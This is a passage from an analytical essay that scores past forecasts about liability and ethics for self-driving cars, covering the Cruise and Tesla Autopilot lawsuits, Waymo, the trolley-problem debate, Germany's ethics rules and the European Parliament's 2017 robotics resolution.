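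The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already named this pattern the **moral crumple zone** in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Marchant and Lindor's article includes an early example. In 1949 an Ohio court blamed a mid-air collision on a pilot rather than the autopilot's design, because those in charge of a plane "under robot control" still had to keep a lookout.

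Elish's idea fits the criminal side of the Tempe case well. Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have stopped the car if she had looked up, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works. A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The idea fits the civil side less well, because Uber paid. Elish described a pattern and did not predict that it would persist, so her idea can't be scored as a prediction, but she described it two years before the crash that became its best-known example.

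### San Francisco, 2023: no driver to blame

The next important case involved a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the taxi's path, and fled. The taxi braked but hit the woman, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. A human had started the accident, but the company was available to sue and could pay. Marchant and Bazzi had predicted that companies would face claims even where their cars did not cause the collision. They already had a small example. A motorcyclist collided with a Cruise test car in 2017, and General Motors settled with him even though the police blamed only him. The 2023 case supports the prediction less clearly, because the taxi itself made a mistake by trying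 to pull over.

Cruise's robotaxis came off the road for reasons other than the settlement. California suspended the company's driverless permits in the month of the crash, partly because Cruise had not been open with officials about the dragging. Cruise later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over its reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in an increasingly competitive market. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, roughly a thousand times the injured woman's reported settlement.

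### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest verdict so far concerns driver assistance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, Insurance Journal reports. The SUV then struck the couple standing beside it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

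McGee settled with the victims separately. In their suit against Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, it did too little to make them pay attention, and it did not brake for obstacles outside its lane.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and the company said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' expert on car design had told the jury that he drove a Model S and considered it the best car he had ever had. Business groups supporting Tesla add in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that a car that brakes for things outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may then hit it.

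Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, instead emphasizes the car's failure to respond to what its cameras detected. In a podcast transcript attached to Tesla's motion, she explains that data recovered from the car showed that the cameras had detected the parked SUV, yet the car neither alerted McGee nor braked. This is a strong point because the car already had the technology to alert him, but it doesn't establish whether he would have reacted in time.

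In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla gives the figure for Angulo's losses as $70 million. Tesla's 33% share of the combined $129 million is about $42.6 million.

| | Losses found by the jury | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.00m | $39.53m | $19.47m |
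| Dillon Angulo | $70.00m | $46.90m | $23.10m |
| Total compensation | $129.00m | $86.43m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages | | | $200.00m |
| Tesla owes | | | $242.57m |

The amounts in the last column match those in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the site CarComplaints. Florida does not make one defendant pay another's share, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.43 million from Tesla. For his share, they have whatever he agreed to pay when he settled.

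Most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, and the same division of fault would usually have left them with nothing. If McGee had been injured and had losses of $10 million, he could have claimed $3.3 million from Tesla in a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, but nothing in a state that bars claims by anyone more than half to blame. Florida switched to the stricter rule in 2023. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla entirely in a fatal case where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

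Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla and want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

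Tesla's savings from such a cut depend on which compensation figure the court multiplies. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the $200 million in punitive damages could stand. Three times Tesla's own share is $127.71 million, which would bring the total down to $170.28 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its share, which would make the total $85.14 million. If the court accepted this and also reduced the compensation as Tesla asks, the total would be about $46 million. Legal fees aside, Tesla would have done better than by accepting the $60 million settlement it rejected before trial only in this last case, according to Electrek (2026).

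The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned on appeal than the finding of a defect. In 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner, another case over a fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla says the evidence there was essentially the same. Appeals judges are usually less willing to overturn a jury's finding about who caused a crash.

Tesla has been settling lawsuits over fatal crashes. In September 2026 it reached a confidential agreement over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and had allowed the plaintiffs to rely on Elon Musk's public claims about it. The driver's family could therefore argue that Tesla had taught him to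 trust the car too much. Tesla had settled another case in June, over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Full Self-Driving was also a driver-assistance system, despite its name.

### Waymo and the robotaxi business in 2026

Automated driving has produced much less litigation, partly because there is still little automated driving. Waymo gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. It added Miami to its five cities in January 2026 and took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February. Baidu and other companies run driverless taxis in China. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

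Waymo develops the driving system, owns the taxis and runs the service, so a victim can sue it without working out whether the software or the operator was at fault. Most claims so far have been unspectacular. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued after a passenger opened the door of a Waymo in front of her, alleging that the system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal safety regulators opened an investigation.

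The best figures on claims come from a study that Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published in December 2024. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had two liability claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and nine for property damage, compared with 78. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, two is a very small number, and both injury claims were still open. Cummings also objects to comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at all, because remote staff monitor the cars and human drivers have no such help. That objection matters for judging the software, but it matters less for liability, since an avoided crash produces no claim whether the software or the staff prevented it.

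These numbers allow a crude check on Marchant and Lindor. If carmakers are to blame for 2.4% of ordinary crashes, they would have faced about 0.6 of the 26 expected injury claims. Waymo, the company behind the car, faced two, roughly three times as many, even though total injury claims fell by 92%. This is the shift Marchant and Lindor described, but it looks affordable. Even if each claim cost $1 million, the bill would be about eight cents a mile, a small fraction of a taxi fare.

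### Three ways to write the rule down

Britain legislated when it had almost no driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer first pays the victim, who can be the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can refuse or reduce payment to an owner who tampered with the software or skipped a safety-critical update. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for many driving offences while the car is driving itself. The government planned to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

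Germany had less to change, because its law already made the keeper of a car strictly liable for the harm it does, whether a person or a computer is driving. In 2017 Germany allowed drivers to hand over control to an automated system, and doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for death and injury to €10 million when such a system is driving. A 2021 law permitted driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can intervene remotely. Victims can also sue the manufacturer, and a new EU directive on defective products will make that easier.

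California has done the least to settle who pays. It requires companies to show they can cover $5 million in damages, and since July 2026 police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Otherwise, victims there rely on existing negligence and product liability law.

### Scoring the forecasts

The forecast that liability would move from drivers to companies was correct for automated driving. Cruise and Waymo, not their passengers, have had to answer for what their cars did. The evidence is settlements and open claims, since the public record contains no major jury verdict against a robotaxi company over an injury. The forecast was fairly easy to make, because there are few other people to sue when a car has no driver. It is too early to judge the broader forecast that manufacturers will one day pay for most everyday accidents.

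Glancy and colleagues were more accurate about driver assistance. They expected plaintiffs in early suits to blame drivers for using automation in the wrong place, and then to bring in the manufacturer for letting them. This closely matches the Benavides case, which reached a verdict nine years later. Villasenor also came close, with the example of a driver who takes over too late and a victim who says the car should have given more warning.

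Marchant and Lindor warned that liability may deter companies from developing automated cars, and that prediction failed. Waymo kept expanding, and the companies that gave up had lost far more money on engineering than on lawsuits. The word "may" makes the prediction hard to disprove, since some smaller firm could have stayed away for fear of being sued, but the article plainly warned of a broader effect. Their more specific claim, that many lawsuits over small design improvements could doom the technology, is rated "condition not met" because those lawsuits did not come.

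Tesla and its supporters are now making the same forecast about driver assistance, that carmakers will abandon safety features if the Benavides verdict stands. It is too early to judge the forecast, but the early signs are against it. Tesla dropped Autopilot from its American range in January 2026, five months after the verdict, but California regulators had just found the name deceptive, and the company steered buyers towards Full Self-Driving, which takes over more of the driving.

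Marchant and Bazzi predicted that punitive damages would be more frequent and larger for automated vehicles than they had been for conventional cars. No robotaxi company has had to pay punitive damages after a trial, so it is too early to judge this forecast. The $200 million award against Tesla is weak evidence for it, because the case concerned driver assistance and the award was smaller, after inflation, than the $101 million that the Georgia jury awarded against General Motors in 1993 (about $225 million in 2025 money).

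The American record so far supports Villasenor's forecast that the courts would cope without new law. The court in Benavides applied existing tests for design defects and divided fault by percentage in the ordinary way. Its result is open to criticism but has a basis in law. The courts were slow, though, and the case was still on appeal more than seven years after the crash. Congress has not adopted the broad protection for manufacturers that Villasenor opposed, and a Florida bill to limit their liability for driver assistance stalled in March 2026, according to 快科技.

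Abraham and Rabin's forecast gets "condition not met" because automated cars are still far from accounting for most accidents. No American state has adopted their scheme. Britain passed a rule a year before their article appeared that requires the insurer to pay first, which gives victims much of what Abraham and Rabin wanted for them, but by different means.

The forecasts of deployment are less precise. In 2014 Villasenor expected many more automation technologies to reach widespread commercial use over the next decade, and thought that fully self-driving cars would take many years longer. Both predictions were correct. The first was easy to make because driver assistance was already spreading, but the second was harder, and car and technology executives soon promised the opposite.

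The digest by Glancy and colleagues assumed that cars capable of level 4 would emerge over the next several years and that companies would sell them to the mass market. The cars did emerge, but mainly as taxis that companies own and passengers hire. That has made liability simpler than most of the forecasters expected, because there is rarely a private owner who might have skipped an update or ignored the manual. The digest also suggested that the law might require all vehicles to be driverless, probably before 2100, and it is too early to judge that prediction.

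## Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

The lawsuits over self-driving cars have mostly been about cars that failed to stop. In the 2010s, though, the best-known ethical question about these cars was whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. Many psychologists, philosophers and journalists thought engineers would have to program an answer, and that society should agree on it before the cars became common.

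### From the trolley to the car

The question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and you can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Philippa Foot devised the problem in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson elaborated it in 1976, according to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (Jaques, 2019). Philosophers used it to ask why killing one person to save five seems acceptable in some situations and monstrous in others.

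By 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus had applied this kind of puzzle to self-driving cars, in an essay that The Frailest Thing's *Beyond the Trolley Car* cites as an early example. The technology writer Nick Carr argued in *Moral code* that someone would have to program a conscience into machines, although no one fully understands what a conscience is. A reader named Dan Miller objected in a comment that such dilemmas are rare, and that in most emergencies a car that protects its driver and a car that protects pedestrians would both stop as fast as possible. Carr answered that people still have to deal with a dilemma even if it is rare, and much of the later debate repeated this exchange.

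### What people said they wanted

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys of a total of 1,928 American residents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

The participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties and 59 if there was no such rule.

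Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own to protect them. They warned that forcing the rule on buyers might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology. Road deaths at the time support this warning, since about 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads. If driverless cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 3,500 deaths, and crashes that force a choice between passenger and pedestrians are very unlikely to kill that many. But this argument is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that the decisions had to be made well before there was a global market for the cars, because waiting for the public to agree could also delay the cars and lead to more deaths.

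The same three researchers also launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors saw 13 unavoidable crashes per session and chose who should die in each. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories. The software generated the crashes from about 26 million possibilities, varying nine features, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

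For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. The difference between young and old was 49 percentage points, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which covers Latin America and France. Respondents from countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those from countries with high economic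 inequality more strongly favoured high-status characters.

The sample was huge but self-selected. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the scenes were also unrealistic, because the car could always identify everyone and predict with certainty who would die. In the example they printed, the car's brakes had failed, so it could not simply stop. They still expected machines to start deciding who lives and who dies "any time now", and wrote that people had to agree on the rules beforehand, however rare the cases were.

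### Germany writes a rule

Germany had an official answer before those results appeared. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, chaired by a former constitutional court judge, that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

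Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A car that steers towards one person to avoid five seems to both offset victims and reduce injuries. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two parts of the rule is to distinguish between lowering everyone's risk in advance, when nobody knows who the victim will be, and singling out a person in the moment. Under rule 8, the commission held that a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under rule 5, engineers should design cars so that these situations do not arise.

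In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). Part of rule 9 became law when an act on driverless cars took effect in July 2021. The bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires the cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The bill's explanatory notes credit the commission and cite the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life.

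German law thus prohibits cars from acting on the Moral Machine visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. It leaves open whether a car may hit one person to save five, as in the original trolley problem. The ban probably made little difference to manufacturers, since a car would have to judge ages reliably in the last second before a crash to use them in deciding whom to hit.

### The dissenters

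Some engineers thought that a car forced to choose a victim must already have made a mistake, as Techdirt reported in *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). Simple physics supports this view. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes hard on a dry road stops in about 13 metres. A dilemma arises only if people appear within roughly that distance on every path the car could take, yet the car still has time to recognise them and steer. Swerving also uses tyre grip that the car needs for braking.

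In his January 2017 essay *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks asked readers how many times they had been forced to decide which group of people to drive into. He called the dilemma a "made up question" that would have no practical impact for the foreseeable future and lead to no practical regulation. A year later, he predicted that no car would, in practice, invoke "some version of a solution for the trolley problem" in an accident before 2050.

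Awad and colleagues answered Brooks's question by arguing that drivers who die in crashes cannot report that they faced a dilemma, and that those who survive may not have realised it. This is a fair point about human drivers but a weaker one about driverless cars, which can record what their sensors detect. The German bill requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data from accidents and near misses. If driverless cars do face these dilemmas, there should eventually be evidence of it.

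Some dissenters cared a great deal about the ethics of driverless cars and thought the trolley problem distracted from it. Jaques called it "precisely the wrong tool" because it misstates the question. For example, the person at the lever decides once, about particular people, while a programmer sets a policy for thousands of cars. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that design choices about how the cars learn to drive matter far more morally. A later post in Communications of the ACM predicts that if a car ever needs a rule for trolley-style choices, a software team will settle it with lawyers and actuaries, and the result won't be "a triumph of ethics".

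### What went wrong instead

None of the crashes behind the best-known lawsuits involved a choice between victims. In Tempe and Key Largo the car should have braked, and in San Francisco the Cruise taxi should have stayed where it stopped. In the summer of 2026, Brooks still listed his trolley prediction as open.

Robotaxis caused ethical problems more often by stopping than by swerving. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars had got in its crews' way dozens of times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections.

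Waymo explained, in a passage Brooks quotes, that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about seven per car if Brooks's guess of a thousand cars is right. The requests came faster than the staff could answer. Waymo paused the service, then announced a software update to let the cars proceed more decisively in a power cut.

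A human adviser is a sensible precaution when one junction loses power, but when half a city loses power, the cars all need help at once. Having too few advisers then harms people who never ordered a taxi, including anyone waiting for an ambulance. Waymo also said it would extend its training for emergency workers, which more than 25,000 had already received. Brooks objected that this gives police and firefighters more to do during a disaster, and asked whether the system would cope with an earthquake. On 4 July 2026, Waymos caused another jam lasting several hours, as crowds gathered for fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge.

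These failures also showed how much the cars depend on remote staff, whom passengers never see. Brooks points out that the companies do not advertise how often these staff step in. This is an ethical problem because residents and officials cannot judge the risk of a mass breakdown without knowing how many cars each remote worker oversees. Cruise's lack of candour after its 2023 crash was a more serious case of the same problem, and it contributed to the loss of the company's California permits.

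German regulators have dealt with remote help in far more detail than with the trolley problem. The 2021 bill requires the keeper to record each intervention by the human supervisor and give the data to the authorities on request. The operating rules posted on Verkehrslexikon require the supervisor to have an engineering or technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. If a stopped car endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road immediately, a rule that addresses what happened in San Francisco much more directly than rule 9 does.

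### Small risks in place of chosen victims

A better defense of the trolley problem than the one about rarity is that a car constantly distributes small risks among the people around it, even when it does not have to hit anyone. Awad and colleagues made this point in their opening paragraph. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, since its passenger is more likely to survive a crash than the motorcyclist.

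In a made-up example, a driverless taxi overtaking a cyclist can either pass close by or move half a metre towards the oncoming traffic. Over 100 million overtakings, passing close by would on average seriously injure three cyclists and injure one passenger, while moving over would injure one cyclist and two passengers. A company that counts everyone equally will have its taxis move over, but one that counts an injury to its passenger as more than twice as bad as one to a cyclist will have them pass close by.

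The dissenters' main objections don't apply to this version, because overtaking is an everyday event, braking does not remove the trade-off, and the car does not need to know anyone's age. It also keeps what was most interesting in the 2016 surveys, because the customer is the passenger rather than the cyclist.

It does little to support the claim of urgency, though. A company can change the passing distance with a software update after seeing the injury figures, so people don't have to agree on the right distance before the first car goes on the road. The surveys also don't show what the distance should be. Respondents considered cases in which someone was certain to die, and a person who would refuse to die for ten strangers might accept an extra 1 in 100 million risk to protect a cyclist.

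The German rules only partly cover this version. Rule 9's list of personal characteristics does not include being a cyclist or a passenger. Under rule 5, the risk to vulnerable road users should be as low as possible, but the bill's accident-avoidance clause covers only avoiding and reducing harm in general. To find out whether companies favour their passengers, a regulator would have to compare the injury rate for each kind of road user with the rate under human drivers. Even if every group is much safer than before, companies could still be dividing the remaining risk unfairly, though the stakes would be lower.

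### Scoring urgency and values separately

The claim of urgency included a forecast that cars would be making life-and-death choices between people "any time now". That forecast failed. Eight years later, after millions of driverless rides, no well-known crash has involved such a choice. "Any time now" is hard to reconcile with the defence that the global market Bonnefon and colleagues had in mind has not arrived yet. The claim also included a recommendation to settle a rule first, which Germany followed at least in part. Waymo's American service grew without waiting for public agreement on a rule.

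The claim that the values at stake matter was partly right. Germany's parliament considered equal treatment important enough to legislate on, and how cars distribute risk is a real moral question. But most of the actual disputes were about honesty and the use of public streets, which the surveys did not cover.

Two conditional forecasts are rated "condition not met". Bonnefon and colleagues expected that a rule requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would put buyers off. Germany's law comes closest to such a rule, but it does not require a car to sacrifice its passenger. In addition, most users of driverless cars are taxi passengers, who do not choose the software. Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. A Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, prompting a federal investigation, but there is no sign that the car was choosing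 between victims.

Brooks's prediction about accidents is not yet due and looks likely to hold, although its wording leaves room for dispute. A German car that hit a dog to avoid a pedestrian would be following a legal rule about whom to spare, and a strict reader might count that as "some version of a solution". His prediction that the debate would lead to no practical regulation failed in 2021, unless the regulation doesn't count as "practical" because it banned something nobody was likely to build.

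In his 2017 essay, he also warned that driverless cars would jam city streets and anger residents. He was right, though he expected the cars to get stuck waiting for pedestrians, and they instead got stuck at traffic lights that had lost power.

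## The European Parliament's case for new liability rules

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, covered every kind of advanced robot. Whereas Germany's accident-avoidance rule governs what a car does before a crash, the Parliament was more concerned with who pays afterwards. It predicted that existing law would fail to identify who should compensate a robot's victims once robots made their own decisions. It also sent the European Commission a long list of requests for new law.

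### From draft to resolution

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, presented a draft report. The committee approved an amended version in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017). The full Parliament debated it on 15 February and voted the next day.

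The resolution has no legal force. The Parliament made its request under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Commission to refuse if it gives its reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017) explains.

Such a request needs the support of a majority of all members, present or not, which in 2017 meant 376 out of 751. The resolution passed with only 20 votes to spare. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the official minutes, records 396 votes for the whole text, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The Parliament's own summary and the tracking website Parltrack wrongly give the result as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The 451 votes were for keeping the word "strictly" in recital AD of the preamble.

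Delvaux was unhappy that members had voted by 328 to 286 against calling for a debate on a basic income, and she blamed a "coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. In the debate recorded by the European Parliament (2017), Michał Boni, who spoke for the civil liberties committee, said that this was not the time for strong rules and that it was better to adapt existing laws and rely on a voluntary code.

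### "The traditional rules will not suffice"

The European Parliament's central forecast, in recital AF, was that "the traditional rules will not suffice to give rise to legal liability" where a robot can take autonomous decisions. It reasoned that those rules would not make it possible to identify the responsible party and make that party pay. Members voted on this recital separately and approved it by 547 votes to 45, far more support than the resolution as a whole received.

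The argument is in the surrounding recitals, AB to AI. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in somebody's hands. Existing rules work when a court can trace the harm to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience will sometimes do things nobody could have foreseen, so some victims will have nobody to claim compensation from.

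This describes the limits of negligence reasonably well but is a poor account of strict liability, which does not depend on what anyone could foresee. The Parliament itself acknowledged in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users "could be held strictly liable" for what a robot does. The biggest problem with the forecast is the word that 138 members voted to delete.

The Parliament also understated the scope of the existing directive on defective products. In recital AH it wrote that the 1985 directive covered only manufacturing defects, and only if the victim could prove the defect. The directive applied to any product that lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, including badly designed ones. The EU's Court of Justice had already relaxed the need for proof in 2015, when it held that a pacemaker could count as defective because devices in its product group failed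 unusually often, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes that ruling and another from June 2017, which allowed national courts to infer a defect in a vaccine from serious and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus.

The 1985 directive had weaknesses that the Parliament could have emphasised. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a "product". Even when the victim knew which company to sue, the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, which is an attractive argument if the robot kept learning in the customer's home. It could also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

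### The responsibility gap

The idea that learning machines leave nobody responsible came from philosophy. The resolution cites no philosophers on this point, but its argument closely follows Andreas Matthias's 2004 article "The responsibility gap". Matthias started from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine controls its behaviour by designing it, and the operator by following the manual. When a machine changes its own rules of behaviour as it runs, neither has enough control. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover everything they do.

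Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets, and the commander did not choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

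Matthias was right that engineers can't predict everything a learning system will do, but that doesn't settle who should compensate the people it harms. A dog's owner cannot predict which visitor it will bite, but many legal systems make the owner pay, and most people do not find this unjust. The owner chose to keep an animal that might bite, and benefits from having it. A company that sells a learning robot has likewise chosen to sell something partly unpredictable. Even negligence law usually requires a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, and a manufacturer can easily foresee that a heavy machine may run into people.

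In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that strict liability could deal with compensation for harm by robots but would leave a "retribution gap", because people also want to punish somebody and may find no one who deserves it. The evidence so far is thin, and the best-known case doesn't fit his prediction. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found a human to punish, and critics complained that she took too much of the blame.

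Sparrow's argument also fits the Parliament's purposes poorly because it concerns war crimes, for which an insurer's payment would not be an adequate response. If a robot knocks a visitor down the stairs, though, such a payment may be most of what she wants from the law.

### What the Parliament asked for

The Parliament made nine main requests on robots and liability, some more firmly than others. In paragraph 59 it only asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but in the annex it wrote that both "should" exist. Limited liability appears only as an option to study.

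| Request in 2017 | Adopted by December 2026? | Nearest equivalent in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of smart robots | No | Definition of an "AI system" in the AI Act (2024) |
| Register of advanced robots | No | Database of high-risk AI systems; registration of drone operators |
| Agency for robotics and AI | No | AI Office within the Commission |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Existing compulsory insurance for cars |
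| Compensation fund | No | Permission for member states to set up schemes |
| Limited liability for contributors to a fund | No | Ban on limiting product liability towards victims |
| Recording "black boxes" | In part | Event logs for high-risk AI; data recorders in new cars |
| Codes of conduct and model licences | No | Voluntary ethics guidelines (2019) |
| Directive on civil law rules on robotics | No | New Product Liability Directive (2024) |

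The Parliament's definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, sensors or data exchange, and the capacity to adapt its behaviour, while learning was optional. EU legislators later defined AI systems without requiring a body, so the law that came closest to fulfilling this request covers much software that the Parliament's definition would have excluded.

The proposed register would have used an individual number to link each robot to the fund that covered it. Anyone who dealt with the robot could have looked up who had paid into the fund and what limits applied to claims for damaged property. The AI Act's database does not do this, because companies register types of system rather than individual machines. Drone rules are closer to the Parliament's proposal, since many operators must register and mark their aircraft.

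The proposed agency would have had its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts to monitor robotics across every sector. The Commission instead set up the AI Office in 2024 as part of its own administration. The office's main regulatory job is to supervise the companies that make general-purpose AI models.

The Parliament modelled its proposed insurance scheme and fund on those for cars. Drivers must have insurance, and a guarantee fund pays when a car is uninsured. The Parliament noted that car insurance covers mistakes by humans, whereas insurance for robots would have to cover everyone in the chain from programmer to user. The lack of either scheme has probably mattered little so far, because the most dangerous civilian robots in public places are self-driving cars, which already have to be insured.

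The incentive for paying into the fund was limited liability. Paragraph 52 seems to confine this to property damage, since the Parliament did not want victims to receive less for an injury merely because a machine had caused it. The 1985 directive had let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items at €70 million or more. Instead of extending limits on liability, the EU abolished that option in the new directive.

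The black box was supposed to record data on every "transaction" a robot carried out, including the logic behind its decisions. EU law now requires less. New cars must have a recorder that stores a few seconds of data around a crash, and high-risk AI systems must be able to log events, but neither requirement would provide an explanation of why a neural network made a particular decision.

The **licences** were lists of principles for designers ("kill switches" should be built in) and users (nobody may turn a robot into a weapon), not permits. Nobody issues such licences, but a few of the principles have become binding in another form. For example, designers were supposed to make robots identifiable as robots, and the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

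Finally, the Parliament wanted a single **directive** on the legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, that is, until some time between 2027 and 2032. It also suggested a principle for dividing responsibility: the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's share should be. The Commission proposed neither. (The Parliament's most controversial suggestion, a future status of "electronic person" for some robots, belongs with the debate on legal personality.)

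### From expert group to withdrawn directive

The Commission chose to study the problem first and set up an expert group in 2018. In November 2019, the group reported that national liability laws already gave victims of new technologies at least basic protection, but it thought the technologies' complexity and opacity could make claims too difficult or expensive. It recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that could cause significant harm in public places, and a lighter burden of proof for victims where a company had failed to record the relevant data.

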